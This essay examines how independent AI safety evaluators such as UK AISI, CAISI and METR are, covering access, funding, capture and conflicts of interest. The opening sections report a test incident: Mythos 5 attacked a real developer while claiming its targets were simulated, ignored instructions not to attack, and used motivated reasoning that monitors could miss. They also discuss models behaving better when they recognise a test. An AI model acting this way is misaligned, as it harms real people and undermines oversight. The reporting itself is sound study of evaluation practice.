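In October, UK AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which examined why the model had behaved this way. During the incident, the model had described the people it was targeting as simulated characters in the exercise. To test whether this belief explained the attack, the researchers went back to the point just before the model submitted the malicious code. They edited its summary of its work so far, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access or asked it directly about the maintainer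 and the rules.

With about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 additions. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%.

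All the models in this experiment except Opus 5.5 often attacked after similar edits, even though these six said when asked that the attack would cause real harm. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three of the seven models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

UK AISI's researchers suspect "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches the conclusion that lets it carry on with its task. Mythos 5 often inferred from weak evidence that its targets were fake, and every clearly invalid argument the researchers identified led to that conclusion. This is a problem for companies that use automated monitors to read a model's reasoning, because a monitor may accept the model's conclusion. Anthropic had already concluded that its monitor would probably have missed a separate Mythos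 5 incident for this reason.

Newer models behaved better, but UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) compares their reports. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, while UK AISI can't rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised a test. If that is why, some of the improvement could disappear in real use. UK AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay experiment because the model was too aware of being in a simulation.

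The incident changed practice at both organisations. UK AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests and is introducing monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes to the company's own containment and monitoring, as well as new practices for outside evaluators. The next day, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incident disclosures. The increase can't be attributed to this incident alone, because Anthropic had disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July. Anthropic released the new models despite the higher estimate.

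### Who checks the evaluator?

UK AISI investigated an incident that it had partly caused. In its August report, the institute openly acknowledges several mistakes, including that staff were too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved and that nobody had set up live monitoring of the test. It also describes itself as having "strong safety practices", but that judgement would be more convincing from someone outside the institute.

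Outside experts disagreed about how serious the mistakes were. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that "you just don't test without monitoring". Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", although he agreed that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

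Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it would look better if the permissive test were mostly to blame, while the institute would look better if the model were. In its first statement, reported in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the company called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely, which drew attention to the test. By October it was calling its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Because the institute and Anthropic had opposing interests, their agreement that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in the comparison is fairly strong evidence.

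Still, the two investigations were not entirely separate, because the teams discussed their findings with each other as they worked and agreed on who could read the unredacted transcripts.

UK AISI has asked METR for an independent review. In August the two were still deciding its scope, and in October the institute was giving METR the transcripts and other access. METR has no stake in defending the test, but the institute chose METR and helped set the scope. METR also depends on Anthropic for early access to models such as Mythos 5. The institute checked its earlier tests itself, scanning about 40,000 transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

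### What would the companies have found anyway?

It is hard to tell how much difference an institute makes, because outsiders can rarely see what the company would have found and fixed without it. Developers have their own testers, pay outside researchers for reports of flaws, and give models to organisations such as METR. When a company credits UK AISI with finding a vulnerability, someone else might have found it soon afterwards, or a criminal might have been the first to find it.

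Companies could make this easier to measure by recording the flaws they already know about before they open an institute's report. Suppose a company has found 40 flaws, the institute finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists, so the institute has added two. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws remain, using a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. If the two teams searched independently and every flaw was equally easy to find, there would be about 40 × 10 ÷ 8 = 50 flaws in total. The teams have found 42, leaving about 8 unfound. The true total would probably be higher, because both teams would tend to find the easy flaws first.

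Even good records would miss some effects of the institute's testing, because these effects change the model before the institute sees it. A company may work harder on its safeguards because it expects the institute to test them, and the institute then finds less and appears less useful. A company might also do less testing of its own because it expects the institute to catch what it misses.

The July incident shows how hard it is to assign credit for a finding. Anthropic says its earlier system cards had described motivated reasoning and the willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. UK AISI's test went further by showing that these tendencies could lead a model to deceive and attack real people.

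Mythos 5.1 comes closest to showing what happens without a British test. According to Jones, it was the first model Anthropic released without submitting it to UK AISI. The institute later included it in the replays of the July incident, where it often attacked in situations where it said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. A test before release might have caught this, but only if the institute had already built the replays, which it created in response to the incident. Anthropic already knew about the underlying problem when it released the model, so a warning from the institute might not have changed its decision.

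## What makes an evaluator independent?

People often call an evaluator independent simply because it is not part of the company whose model it tests. UK AISI and METR both qualify on that basis, although each needs a developer's agreement to test a closed model before release. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, use a stricter definition with three conditions:

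- The evaluators judge methods and results for themselves and communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever provides the resources for the test.
- They are able to run tests and repeat them.
- Their institution can keep assessing models over time.

An evaluator has to meet all three conditions. The first covers political as well as commercial pressure, because the researchers count funding among the resources a test depends on. A minister who funds an institute and blocks its report undermines its independence just as a company would. The word "undue" leaves some room for argument. A company that points out a factual error is influencing the report, but few people would object.

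### Why one condition does not secure the others

An evaluator that is free to publish may still be unable to repeat its tests if a developer withdraws access. Masakhane, a community of African researchers, designed a benchmark called Uhura in six African languages and published the results independently. But it tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the companies' online services, using free credits from OpenAI. Either company could have ended the work on its models by closing the researchers' account.

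CAISI had the staff and access to test the leading American models in 2026, but the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments in June.

An evaluator that can run its tests and publish the results may still lack the money to continue. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, designed, ran and published a study of speech recognition using about 20 hours of computing time. A foundation grant paid for that time, and any further work depends on another grant.

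Refusing a developer's money removes one source of influence but can leave others. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free usage. An evaluator's independence can also vary from test to test. In early 2025 METR assessed two open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without the company's involvement.

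### The AEF-1 standard

In December 2025, Conrad Stosz and colleagues wrote AEF-1 for the AI Evaluator Forum. It sets minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations. Transluce's launch notice for the forum, *AI Evaluator Forum*, describes it as a network of independent evaluation organisations. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped develop the standard, describes under five headings how it meets AEF-1.

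The first is access and resources. At a minimum, evaluators need open-ended query access, the ability to send the model any prompts they choose. Ideally they can also examine its internals. They need enough time, and enough computing power to explore unexpected results. SecureBio asks for a version close to the one planned for release and another without safety filters or safety training. If it considers its access insufficient, it says so in its public report. Developers don't always allow enough time. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites the standard's drafters on developers who demanded extremely fast results.

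The second heading is conflicts of interest. An evaluator may take money from the company it assesses, but the payment must not depend on the results, and the evaluator must disclose any financial dependence. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, takes no payment for other assessments, and discloses which arrangement applies. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a fixed fee isn't enough, since an evaluator may still believe that future work or access depends on a favourable report.

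The third heading is analytic autonomy, which means that the evaluator decides what to test, how to test it and how to present the results. SecureBio lets developers read its reports before publication, but only to identify confidential business information.

The fourth is transparency about methods and results. SecureBio discloses which evaluations it ran, the tools and settings it used, which version of the model it had, and how long it had access. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* adds that evaluators should describe the kind of user a test represents. A model that gives little help to a typical user might still help a skilled attacker.

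The last heading, protection of sensitive information, limits the fourth. An evaluator may withhold material that would help someone cause harm or that belongs to the company. SecureBio does not let developers remove a result for being unfavourable, and it tells readers if a redaction affects the conclusions.

A contract can follow that rule on redaction and still let a company avoid bad publicity. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) supports a similar rule, but also suggests that a contract could let a developer withdraw from an assessment before the findings are published. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but a company that could not delete a bad finding might then be able to block publication of the whole report.

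AEF-1 sets demanding conditions for a single test. Adan and colleagues looked at eight evaluations by African teams and found none that documented all of the minimum conditions, though they add that few academic evaluations anywhere would. But the standard does much less to protect continued access, so an evaluator that meets every condition this month could lose access to the developer's models the next.

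### Being independent and being seen to be

Accountants distinguish between independence of mind and independence in appearance. Auditors have independence of mind if they reach their conclusions without giving in to pressure. They have independence in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew the facts would trust them to do so. The profession requires both because investors can't see what an auditor was thinking. An auditor who owns shares in a client may write a fair report, but readers can't tell it from a biased one.

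Many of the rules for auditors therefore concern how a relationship looks. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors of AI companies to hold no shares in them directly, and they suggest a public register of auditors' financial interests. They also want audit firms not to rely on a single client for a "material" share of their revenue, meaning a share that "could reasonably be seen as threatening the auditor's independence". Other fields often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. A firm with clients of equal size would need at least seven to keep each below 15%. Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher limit because there are so few frontier developers.

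Secrecy can make an evaluator look less independent even when nothing improper has happened, as with CAISI's unpublished agreements with developers. A reviewer can also look less independent when the body under review chose it, as UK AISI did when it asked METR to examine the July hacking test.

An evaluator can also appear independent and still be biased. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators may hold strong views about AI as long as those views don't determine their findings in advance. They compare the problem to one in forensic science, which had to develop safeguards because expertise and good intentions don't prevent bias. A register of financial interests would not reveal this kind of bias. Preregistration, which UK AISI already uses, offers some protection.

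### Control over the design and control over the infrastructure

Adan and colleagues developed a framework called PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence, to examine what an evaluator depends on.

Power over an evaluation has two parts. Design authority is control over what to test, what counts as harm and how to score the answers. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access the test needs. An evaluator can have either one without the other. It can also have only a small share of design authority, for example if it writes some of the questions but another organisation sets the scoring rules.

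Access means the terms on which others provide the infrastructure, including how long access lasts, whether the evaluator can renew it and what the evaluator may publish. Adequacy means that the evaluation is rigorous enough for its purpose and suits the place where people will use the model. Independence results from these arrangements. An independent evaluator can choose what to test, run the test, publish the results and continue its work without anyone else's approval.

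The two kinds of authority give four combinations:

| | Controls the infrastructure | Does not control the infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| **Controls the design** | Constrained independence: limited mainly by money or scale | Dependent innovation: designs a test but needs others in order to run or sustain it |
| **Does not control the design** | Execution without design: runs tests that others designed | Extractive collaboration: contributes data or labour to others' tests |

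The researchers applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Only the two projects with full control of both design and infrastructure received a high rating for independence. These were Sunbird's speech study and SAfriSenti, in which South African universities studied sentiment in tweets using their own computers, paid cloud services and volunteers. Projects that controlled the design but not the infrastructure were never rated higher than "partial".

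This result is less surprising than it sounds because the researchers' definition of independence includes the ability to run and repeat tests. A team without infrastructure therefore can't get a high rating. The researchers acknowledge that the link between infrastructure and independence is "partly built into the definitions" and describe the result as a documented pattern, not a statistical finding.

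The ratings also depend on how the researchers classified funding. They treated a foundation grant as the evaluator's own resource because the foundation could not withdraw it at will during the funded period. They did not treat a technology company's free credits as fully under the evaluator's control. This distinction is reasonable for a single study, but a foundation can decline to renew a grant. Sunbird's high rating therefore reflects its freedom during the study more than its future independence.

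### Who ran the models in three international tests?

Adan and colleagues also asked whether the same division appears among richer countries. They examined the three joint tests published by the international network of government institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

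| Joint test | Subject | Institutes that led and ran models | Others that ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One model, Llama 3.1 405B, on three benchmarks | Singapore, UK, US | None documented |
| February 2025 | Safety in ten languages; cybersecurity | Singapore, Japan, UK | Australia |
| July 2025 | AI agents: data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity | Singapore, UK | Australia, France, South Korea, EU |

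The researchers made one record for each institute in each test. The United States did not take part in the third test, so there are 29 records. Seven contain no documented role, because the report on the first test names only its three leaders. Institutes ran models in 13 of the other 22, including all eight in which they led. Kenya and Canada are the only members with no documented model runs in any test.

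Kenya contributed more over time without gaining more control over the infrastructure. In February 2025, its staff reviewed the models' answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In July, they also created ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, with tools for the agents to use. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored the answers with its own instruments. The published records don't show whether Kenya could run the tasks again on a newer model.

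In July 2025, the automated scoring tools disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on which model did the scoring. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues point out that the people best placed to notice such errors had the least control over the scoring. That lack of control can't fully explain the disagreement, because in the February test disagreement was highest for Japanese, at 18.9%, even though Japan was one of the leaders and ran its own tests.

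Developers' refusals don't explain how the institutes divided the work, at least in the February language test. Singapore used two open-weight models, which other institutes with enough hardware could have run without the developers' permission. The institutes may simply have agreed to specialise. Although Canada is a rich country, its staff did work similar to Kenya's, translating material and reviewing answers. The records don't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

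The reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, so a missing record doesn't prove that an institute ran no models. Kenya's part in two of the joint tests also accounts for two of the twelve African cases, so the second analysis does not independently confirm the first. The records only compare the institutes with one another, so the fact that the UK helped to lead all three tests does not show that its institute is free from pressure by developers or ministers.

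The researchers found no further joint tests published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2026 the network instead issued guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements, which could catch errors like those in the earlier joint tests. But it covers using existing evaluations, not creating new ones, so it helps institutes more with running other people's tests than with designing their own.

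### A worked example

Suppose a government institute has its own expert staff and plenty of computing power. A developer lets it send prompts to a new closed model for two weeks. The institute must get the developer's consent before it publishes anything. Measured against Adan and colleagues' three conditions, with the first two split into their parts, the institute does as follows:

| Condition | The institute's position | Result |
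|---|---|---|
| Free judgement | Its staff choose the tests and interpret the results | Pass |
| Free publication | The developer can block the report | Fail |
| Ability to run tests | It has staff and two weeks of access | Pass, for shorter tests |
| Ability to repeat tests | Its access ends after two weeks | Fail |
| Continuity | It has no right to test the next model | Fail |

In PAAI terms this is dependent innovation, because the institute controls the design of the evaluation but not access to the model, and its own computing power is little help when the model is closed. Under AEF-1, the open-ended queries meet the minimum for technical access, but two weeks may be too short to evaluate the most serious risks. The consent clause breaches analytic autonomy.

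The most useful single change would be to replace the consent clause with a right for the institute to publish after a short review by the developer. The developer could correct factual errors and ask the institute to remove confidential details, but could not block the report or delete an unfavourable result.

Longer access would produce better evidence, but the developer could still choose which evidence the public sees. Suppose the institute tests ten models and finds serious flaws in four. The developers consent to the publication of all six favourable reports and one of the critical ones. Only one of the seven published reports (14%) then describes a serious flaw, although the institute found serious flaws in 40% of the models it tested. More thorough testing would not correct this, and might make it worse by finding more flaws for developers to suppress.

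A right to publish would also let the institute disclose its other weaknesses, for example that two weeks was too short or that the developer refused to provide a version without safeguards. Readers could then give the results less weight. If the only aim were to help the developer repair its model, longer access might be more useful, since the institute can report flaws privately. Neither a right to publish nor longer access would give the institute a right to test the next model, and a developer that disliked the first report could refuse further testing.

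## How can dependence on AI companies weaken a public institute's judgement?

A public institute that needs AI companies' models, engineers and goodwill has reasons to judge those companies leniently. Even without a bribe or a threat, it might soften a finding to keep its access, skip a test that a company finds inconvenient, or come to share the company's view of which risks matter.

An arrangement that rewards gentle judgements creates a structural risk of bias. Showing that an institute has given in to that pressure requires further evidence, such as a draft report that became milder after a company complained. There is plenty of public evidence of structural risk at UK AISI and CAISI, but very little that would settle whether either has softened a finding for a company.

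### Capture by interest, information and culture

Regulatory capture happens when a public body comes to serve the industry it should be checking. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Companies want things only the state can grant, such as subsidies or limits on new competitors, and offer politicians votes and money in return. A few companies with a lot at stake organise more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little.

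Later writers described capture that doesn't depend on an exchange of favours. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the legal scholar Wendy Wagner showed how companies can dominate a regulator by overwhelming it with technical material that other groups lack the resources to answer. James Kwak's *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) argued that regulators can adopt an industry's outlook because they identify with its people, look up to them and meet them often.

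Stigler's theory fits a body like UK AISI poorly, because the institute cannot grant subsidies or licences or set prices. The most it can give a company is credibility. Theories of capture through information and culture fit better, although Wagner described regulators with too much information, whereas an institute has too little and depends on what the company chooses to share. The cultural theory fits because many of the institute's senior staff learned their skills at the companies whose models they test.

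Commercial interest would matter more if an institute gained formal powers. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft federal bill from June 2026 under which CAISI would license the private bodies that assess frontier models. CAISI would then control entry to a market, which is one of the favours Stigler said industries seek from government.

### Fear of losing access

If institute staff think a harsh report could lead a company to deny them access to its next model, they have a reason to tone the report down, even if nobody at the company has mentioned that possibility.

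As an example with invented numbers, suppose an institute expects to test four more of a company's models and values each test at 10. It has found a serious flaw, and it values publishing the finding in full, instead of in softer words, at 8. It believes that full publication carries a 30% risk of losing all four tests, so the expected loss from publishing is 0.3 × 4 × 10 = 12. This outweighs the 8 it would gain, so the institute softens its report.

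A legal right of access reverses the result. If the company can't refuse the next four tests, the institute gains 8 by publishing and loses nothing. Even if the right doesn't always work, publishing is the better choice whenever the risk of losing those tests, worth 40 in total, is below 8 ÷ 40, or 20%.

But a law may require the company to give the institute access to the model without requiring the help that makes a test useful, such as advice from the engineers who know the model best. In the last row of the table, that voluntary help accounts for 7 of the 10 points each test is worth, and the company can still withdraw it.

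| Situation | Value at risk | Risk of loss | Expected cost | Gain from publishing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access, four tests ahead | 40 | 30% | 12 | 8 | Soften |
| Voluntary access, two tests ahead | 20 | 30% | 6 | 8 | Publish |
| Full legal right of access | 40 | 0% | 0 | 8 | Publish |
| Legal right to the model only | 28 | 30% | 8.4 | 8 | Soften |

The model leaves out the institute's reputation. If people learned that the institute softens its reports, and each later test became worth 9 instead of 10, softening would reduce the total value by a further 4 and the two choices would be worth the same. An institute that cares about its long-term credibility therefore has a selfish reason to publish.

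The model also shows why a lack of retaliation is weak evidence of an institute's independence. If the institute softens its reports out of caution, the company has no reason to retaliate, and the two appear to have a very good relationship.

The closest thing to a real case is Anthropic's launch of Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving UK AISI access beforehand. In August, the institute had reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had targeted a real software project during a test. Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that similar American organisations did get access. The order of events looks like retaliation, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave no reason for the exclusion and did not link it to the July findings.

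The White House's request that American officials test new models first is a better-supported explanation for the loss of access. Stan reported that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that a senior official called this the policy for "every new frontier model". Anthropic's launch announcement also said it was working with the US government to extend access to international partners. However, this explanation is incomplete, because Jones reported that UK AISI did test OpenAI's Astra that same week. American officials may have already finished with Astra, or the policy may have been looser than the senior official suggested. Either way, the evidence shows a loss of access but doesn't establish that it was a punishment.

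UK AISI's next steps are evidence that its judgement had not softened. On 23 October, less than two weeks after The Straits Times relayed the news that Washington had dropped its request, the institute published its investigation of Mythos 5. It had just regained its access and had a lot to lose, but its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) still treated the model's own failings as a contributing cause of the incident. In the technical report, Järviniemi and colleagues advised evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model seems to think it is in a simulation, which a developer could otherwise offer as a convenient excuse.

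This case was easier than most, though, because the incident was already public, Anthropic had published its own critical analysis, and the institute had its part in the incident to explain. Disclosing a serious flaw that nobody else knew about would take more courage.

Researchers could look for signs that dependence softens an institute's judgement by comparing its reports on closed models with its reports on open-weight models, which developers can't withdraw after release. The AI Security Institute has evaluated the hacking abilities of both kinds, including the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. A harsher tone towards the open models would be consistent with softening but wouldn't prove it, because the difference might also be due to weaker safeguards or to politics, as both of those models are Chinese.

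### Influence over scope and timing

A developer can affect what a report says without asking for any changes. If it hands over a model late, staff have to drop some of the planned tests. They then report accurately on the tests they ran, but many readers will be reassured when the report mentions no problems in the areas that weren't tested.

UK AISI has three levels of testing. If staff run them in sequence, they can begin the deepest tests only after two to four weeks, and those tests take several weeks more. A company that allows only three weeks for testing therefore in effect rules out the deepest tests, whether or not it means to.

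Brundage and colleagues say that developers can "substantially influence" the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. Kalkar and colleagues go further, saying that frontier companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays and how people interpret the results. Their description fits testing that a company commissions, but it overstates companies' control over a public institute, which decides which risks to assess and employs its own staff. The institute still can't choose the release date or the version of the model it receives.

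OpenAI's decision to supply an unfinished version of o1 probably kept safeguards out of the 2024 test, but there is no evidence that the company intended this. A company with nothing to hide could easily cause the same limitation by rushing to finish a product.

An institute may also gradually adapt its methods to what companies allow. UK AISI prepares its tests in advance, so it might naturally invest most in tests that staff expect to be able to run, and least in those that need many weeks or deep access to the model's internals. After a few years, its standard for a thorough evaluation might match what companies find convenient, even if nobody had made a bad decision.

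This is a prediction, and some of the evidence is against it. The AI Security Institute has publicly asked for the access it needs for good evaluations, which it would have stopped doing if it had fully adapted to the companies' terms.

### Confidentiality and review before publication

Evaluators handle trade secrets and information that could help an attacker, so some secrecy is unavoidable. The AI Security Institute divides its staff into groups that see only what they need. It gives each major company and each pre-deployment test its own code name. These precautions protect the companies, but they also leave fewer colleagues who know enough to challenge a weak conclusion.

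A developer that reviews a report before publication can correct mistakes, but it can also argue about wording. Suppose an institute writes in a draft that a model completed a dangerous task in eight of ten attempts. The company objects that the exact figure would help attackers, and the institute instead publishes that the model "provided some assistance". The new wording is true but much weaker. An institute that wants to publish on time and keep working with the same people may not contest every such change.

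Outsiders would struggle to detect commercial influence on an institute's judgement. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely reveals whether evaluators softened or withheld negative findings. Outsiders have even less information about CAISI, because its agreements with developers are secret and, as ABC News reported in November 2026, it has stopped publishing its research.

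UK AISI drafts its report before a test begins, which could help here. The institute could leave a copy of the draft with someone outside the test team and later publish it with the dangerous details removed. Readers could then compare the planned claims with the final ones, and the institute would have to explain any differences, which would often have innocent causes.

### Movement of staff

Institute staff who used to work at an AI company may still own its shares, trust former colleagues too readily or take the company's assumptions for granted. Staff who hope to join a company may avoid offending it. A ban on owning shares leaves the other problems unresolved.

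Several of UK AISI's leaders came from AI companies. Besides the research leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, they include Jade Leung, who led OpenAI's governance team before becoming the institute's chief technology officer, according to the AI Security Institute. These moves create a structural risk, but they are not evidence that anyone favoured a former employer.

A recent British dispute over staff movement involved ARIA, a public body that funds cutting-edge research, much of it related to AI. Its chair, Matt Clifford, who used to advise the Prime Minister on AI, accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 and planned to stay on as chair. In a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest". She asked how the government would protect commercially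 valuable information, and whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal, in which an official steps aside from particular decisions. The question about recusal also applies to an AI institute, because if most of its work concerns three or four companies, an official who steps aside from decisions about one of them may not have much left to do.

Cultural influence is harder to establish. Kalkar and colleagues argue that testing on the companies' terms encourages a narrow idea of what evaluation is for, centred on the developer and on catastrophic risks from the model itself. They want more attention to everyday harms and to the settings in which people use AI. UK AISI's move away from testing for bias seems to fit this criticism. But ministers had also changed the institute's name and emphasis, which explains the move at least as well as its staff's backgrounds do. The critics also have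 a stake in the argument, because they work for organisations that promote a different kind of evaluation.

People who have worked at an AI company don't always sympathise with it. Jones reported that Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, saying "Neither company is acting with responsibility". An institute that refused to hire from the industry would exclude critics like him as well as people who still admire their former employers.

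### Money, computing power and joint research

Money from a developer can influence an institute even if it doesn't fund any particular test. If a company funds a research programme, the people who run the programme will want the funding renewed. They may steer their research towards questions the company likes, or object when a colleague in another team plans a report that could damage the company. Free computing power can have the same effect, and staff may find it harder to give up than cash because they have built their experiments around it.

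UK AISI gets its core budget of £66 million a year from the government, so no developer could close it by withdrawing support. But some companies help fund its wider work. In July 2025 the government launched the Alignment Project, a grant programme led by the institute for research on making AI behave as intended, and named Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the backers. The companies' contributions are small compared with the core budget. They supplied only part of the institute's total grant funding, which it puts at more than £15 million. A conflict of interest can still arise, because Anthropic is a partner in the grant programme and the institute tests its models.

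The AI Security Institute also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, and describes it as "deepening our partnership". Joint research gives both sides a reason to stay on good terms, because scientists on a shared project need each other's time and data and share credit for the result. If the institute's test team found something embarrassing in Google DeepMind's next model, publishing it could disrupt their colleagues' work. Separate teams and managers would reduce this pressure, though a director who oversees both teams would still feel it.

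It is less clear who pays for the use of closed models. UK AISI has let a model use up to 100 million tokens on a single hacking exercise, so repeated tests can be expensive. The institute lists public money, public computers and pre-deployment access among its resources, but does not say whether developers charge for usage. It could answer this by publishing the value and conditions of any free credits it receives. Free usage during a test is less worrying than a research grant, because the company is helping to pay for a test of its own product, but it becomes a problem if the company can cut the allowance when it dislikes the results.

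### Adviser and judge

The AI Security Institute describes independent evaluators as a source of verification for companies' claims and as "a constructive partner to frontier AI developers". The two roles can conflict. Suppose the institute recommends a new filter and the company installs it. When the institute tests the next model, it is also testing its own advice. A bad result would embarrass both sides, and staff who believe in the filter may easily explain away a failure. Accountants call this a self-review threat, and it can bias even people who have no financial interest.

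The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) can't easily avoid the conflict between advising companies and judging them, because much of its value comes from helping companies repair flaws. It says its close work with developers enables it to "support their safety-related decisions". It has also recommended safety practices to the industry, so it may later have to judge companies that followed them. One practical protection is to assign each test to people who had no part in the advice. Staff whose job is to break safeguards also take some pride in succeeding, whoever designed the safeguards.

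Jade Leung's two posts created a similar conflict inside the government. As chief technology officer she helped lead the testing of companies' models, and as the Prime Minister's AI adviser she worked on economic growth. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the AI minister credits her with establishing AI Growth Zones across Britain. A government that wants AI investment has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that might provide it. Leung gave up both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. Her new posts still combine work for the institute with policy advice, but both concern security. There is no evidence that holding the two earlier posts together affected a test, and it may have helped the institute's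 warnings reach the Prime Minister.

### Published rules on conflicts of interest

The most detailed public rules for UK AISI concern Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who became chair of its predecessor in June 2023. At the time, he held shares in Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI, all of which were within that body's scope. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, he sold his shares in the first three and arranged to receive no personal gain from Stability AI. He sold the shares at their value when he became chair, so he could not profit from any later rise.

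Hogarth kept his job as a partner at the investment firm Plural, but agreed to stay out of its decisions about companies directly within the institute's scope and out of government purchasing decisions in which he had a financial interest. He also agreed not to share non-public information with his outside interests. These rules on money are fairly strict, but the published summary sets no waiting period before he can take a job with a company the institute tests, and it doesn't mention friendships, former colleagues or joint research.

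It also covers only the chair, who does not run the tests. It doesn't show whether the technical leaders still hold shares in their former employers. General civil service rules also cover outside interests and later jobs, so a gap in this document doesn't mean staff are unrestricted. A public register for everyone who designs tests or approves reports, like the one suggested for private auditors, would let outsiders check. Brundage and colleagues also recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between companies and auditors, which would suit a public institute too.

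Secondments need their own rules because staff on loan from a company expect to go back. The institute's founding paper included plans for companies to lend staff. EPSRC, a British public body that funds engineering and science, has published rules for people it borrows from other institutions. They must declare their interests every year and may not use EPSRC's confidential information in their other jobs. Meeting minutes record any conflict and how it was handled. An AI institute would probably also need to keep borrowed staff away from tests of models made by their employer or its competitors.

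In the United States, federal criminal law generally bars government employees, including CAISI's, from taking part in matters that affect their own finances. This ban is stronger than an entry in a register, but it does little to prevent staff from sharing the developers' outlook. CAISI's agreements with developers might contain rules on lent staff, free usage or joint research, but outsiders can't tell because the agreements are secret.

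### The case for working closely

Keeping AI companies at a distance also has drawbacks for an institute. A company's engineers are more likely to be candid with people they trust, for example about which safeguards they had to rush. If relations were hostile, the company's lawyers would probably answer the institute's questions instead, and the institute would learn less.

Trust between testers and developers also speeds up repairs. A tester who can call the right engineer may get a flaw fixed before release, whereas a formal report might not arrive until afterwards. Users benefit even if the public never hears of the flaw.

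An institute without industry experience could easily miss more flaws than an institute with close ties to companies would leave out of its report. Suppose a model has ten serious flaws. An expert institute with close ties finds eight and reports six, while a distant institute with less experience finds four and reports them all. The public learns of two more flaws from the expert institute, and the company gets the chance to fix eight instead of four. In this invented example, the expert institute would have to omit half of its findings before its report was no more informative than the other.

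The comparison overrates the friendly institute because it counts all flaws equally. An institute that wants to protect its relationship with a company will omit the findings that embarrass the company most, and those may well be the ones the public most needs to know. Readers could learn less from six minor flaws than from four that include the worst.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes a middle position it calls "trust but verify". Drawing on case studies from consumer products and energy, it favours using the industry's expertise while building strong ways to verify its safety claims independently. An institute could apply this by letting a company's engineers help to set up a test and correct factual errors, while giving the final say on the findings to staff who neither negotiate access nor work on joint projects. The people deciding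 how to word a serious finding would then not be the ones who have to ask for the next model. This would not remove the fear of losing access, because the company would still know which institute had published the report.

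## How can a government undermine its own institute?

A government has more control over a public institute than a company does, because it chooses the director, sets the budget and mandate, and decides what the public gets to read, while a company can only withhold things such as a model or an engineer's time. Officials undermine the institute when they hide or alter findings for political reasons, or leave it without the leadership, authority or access it needs. A new director or a change of priorities does not in itself undermine it, because elected governments are entitled to direct public bodies.

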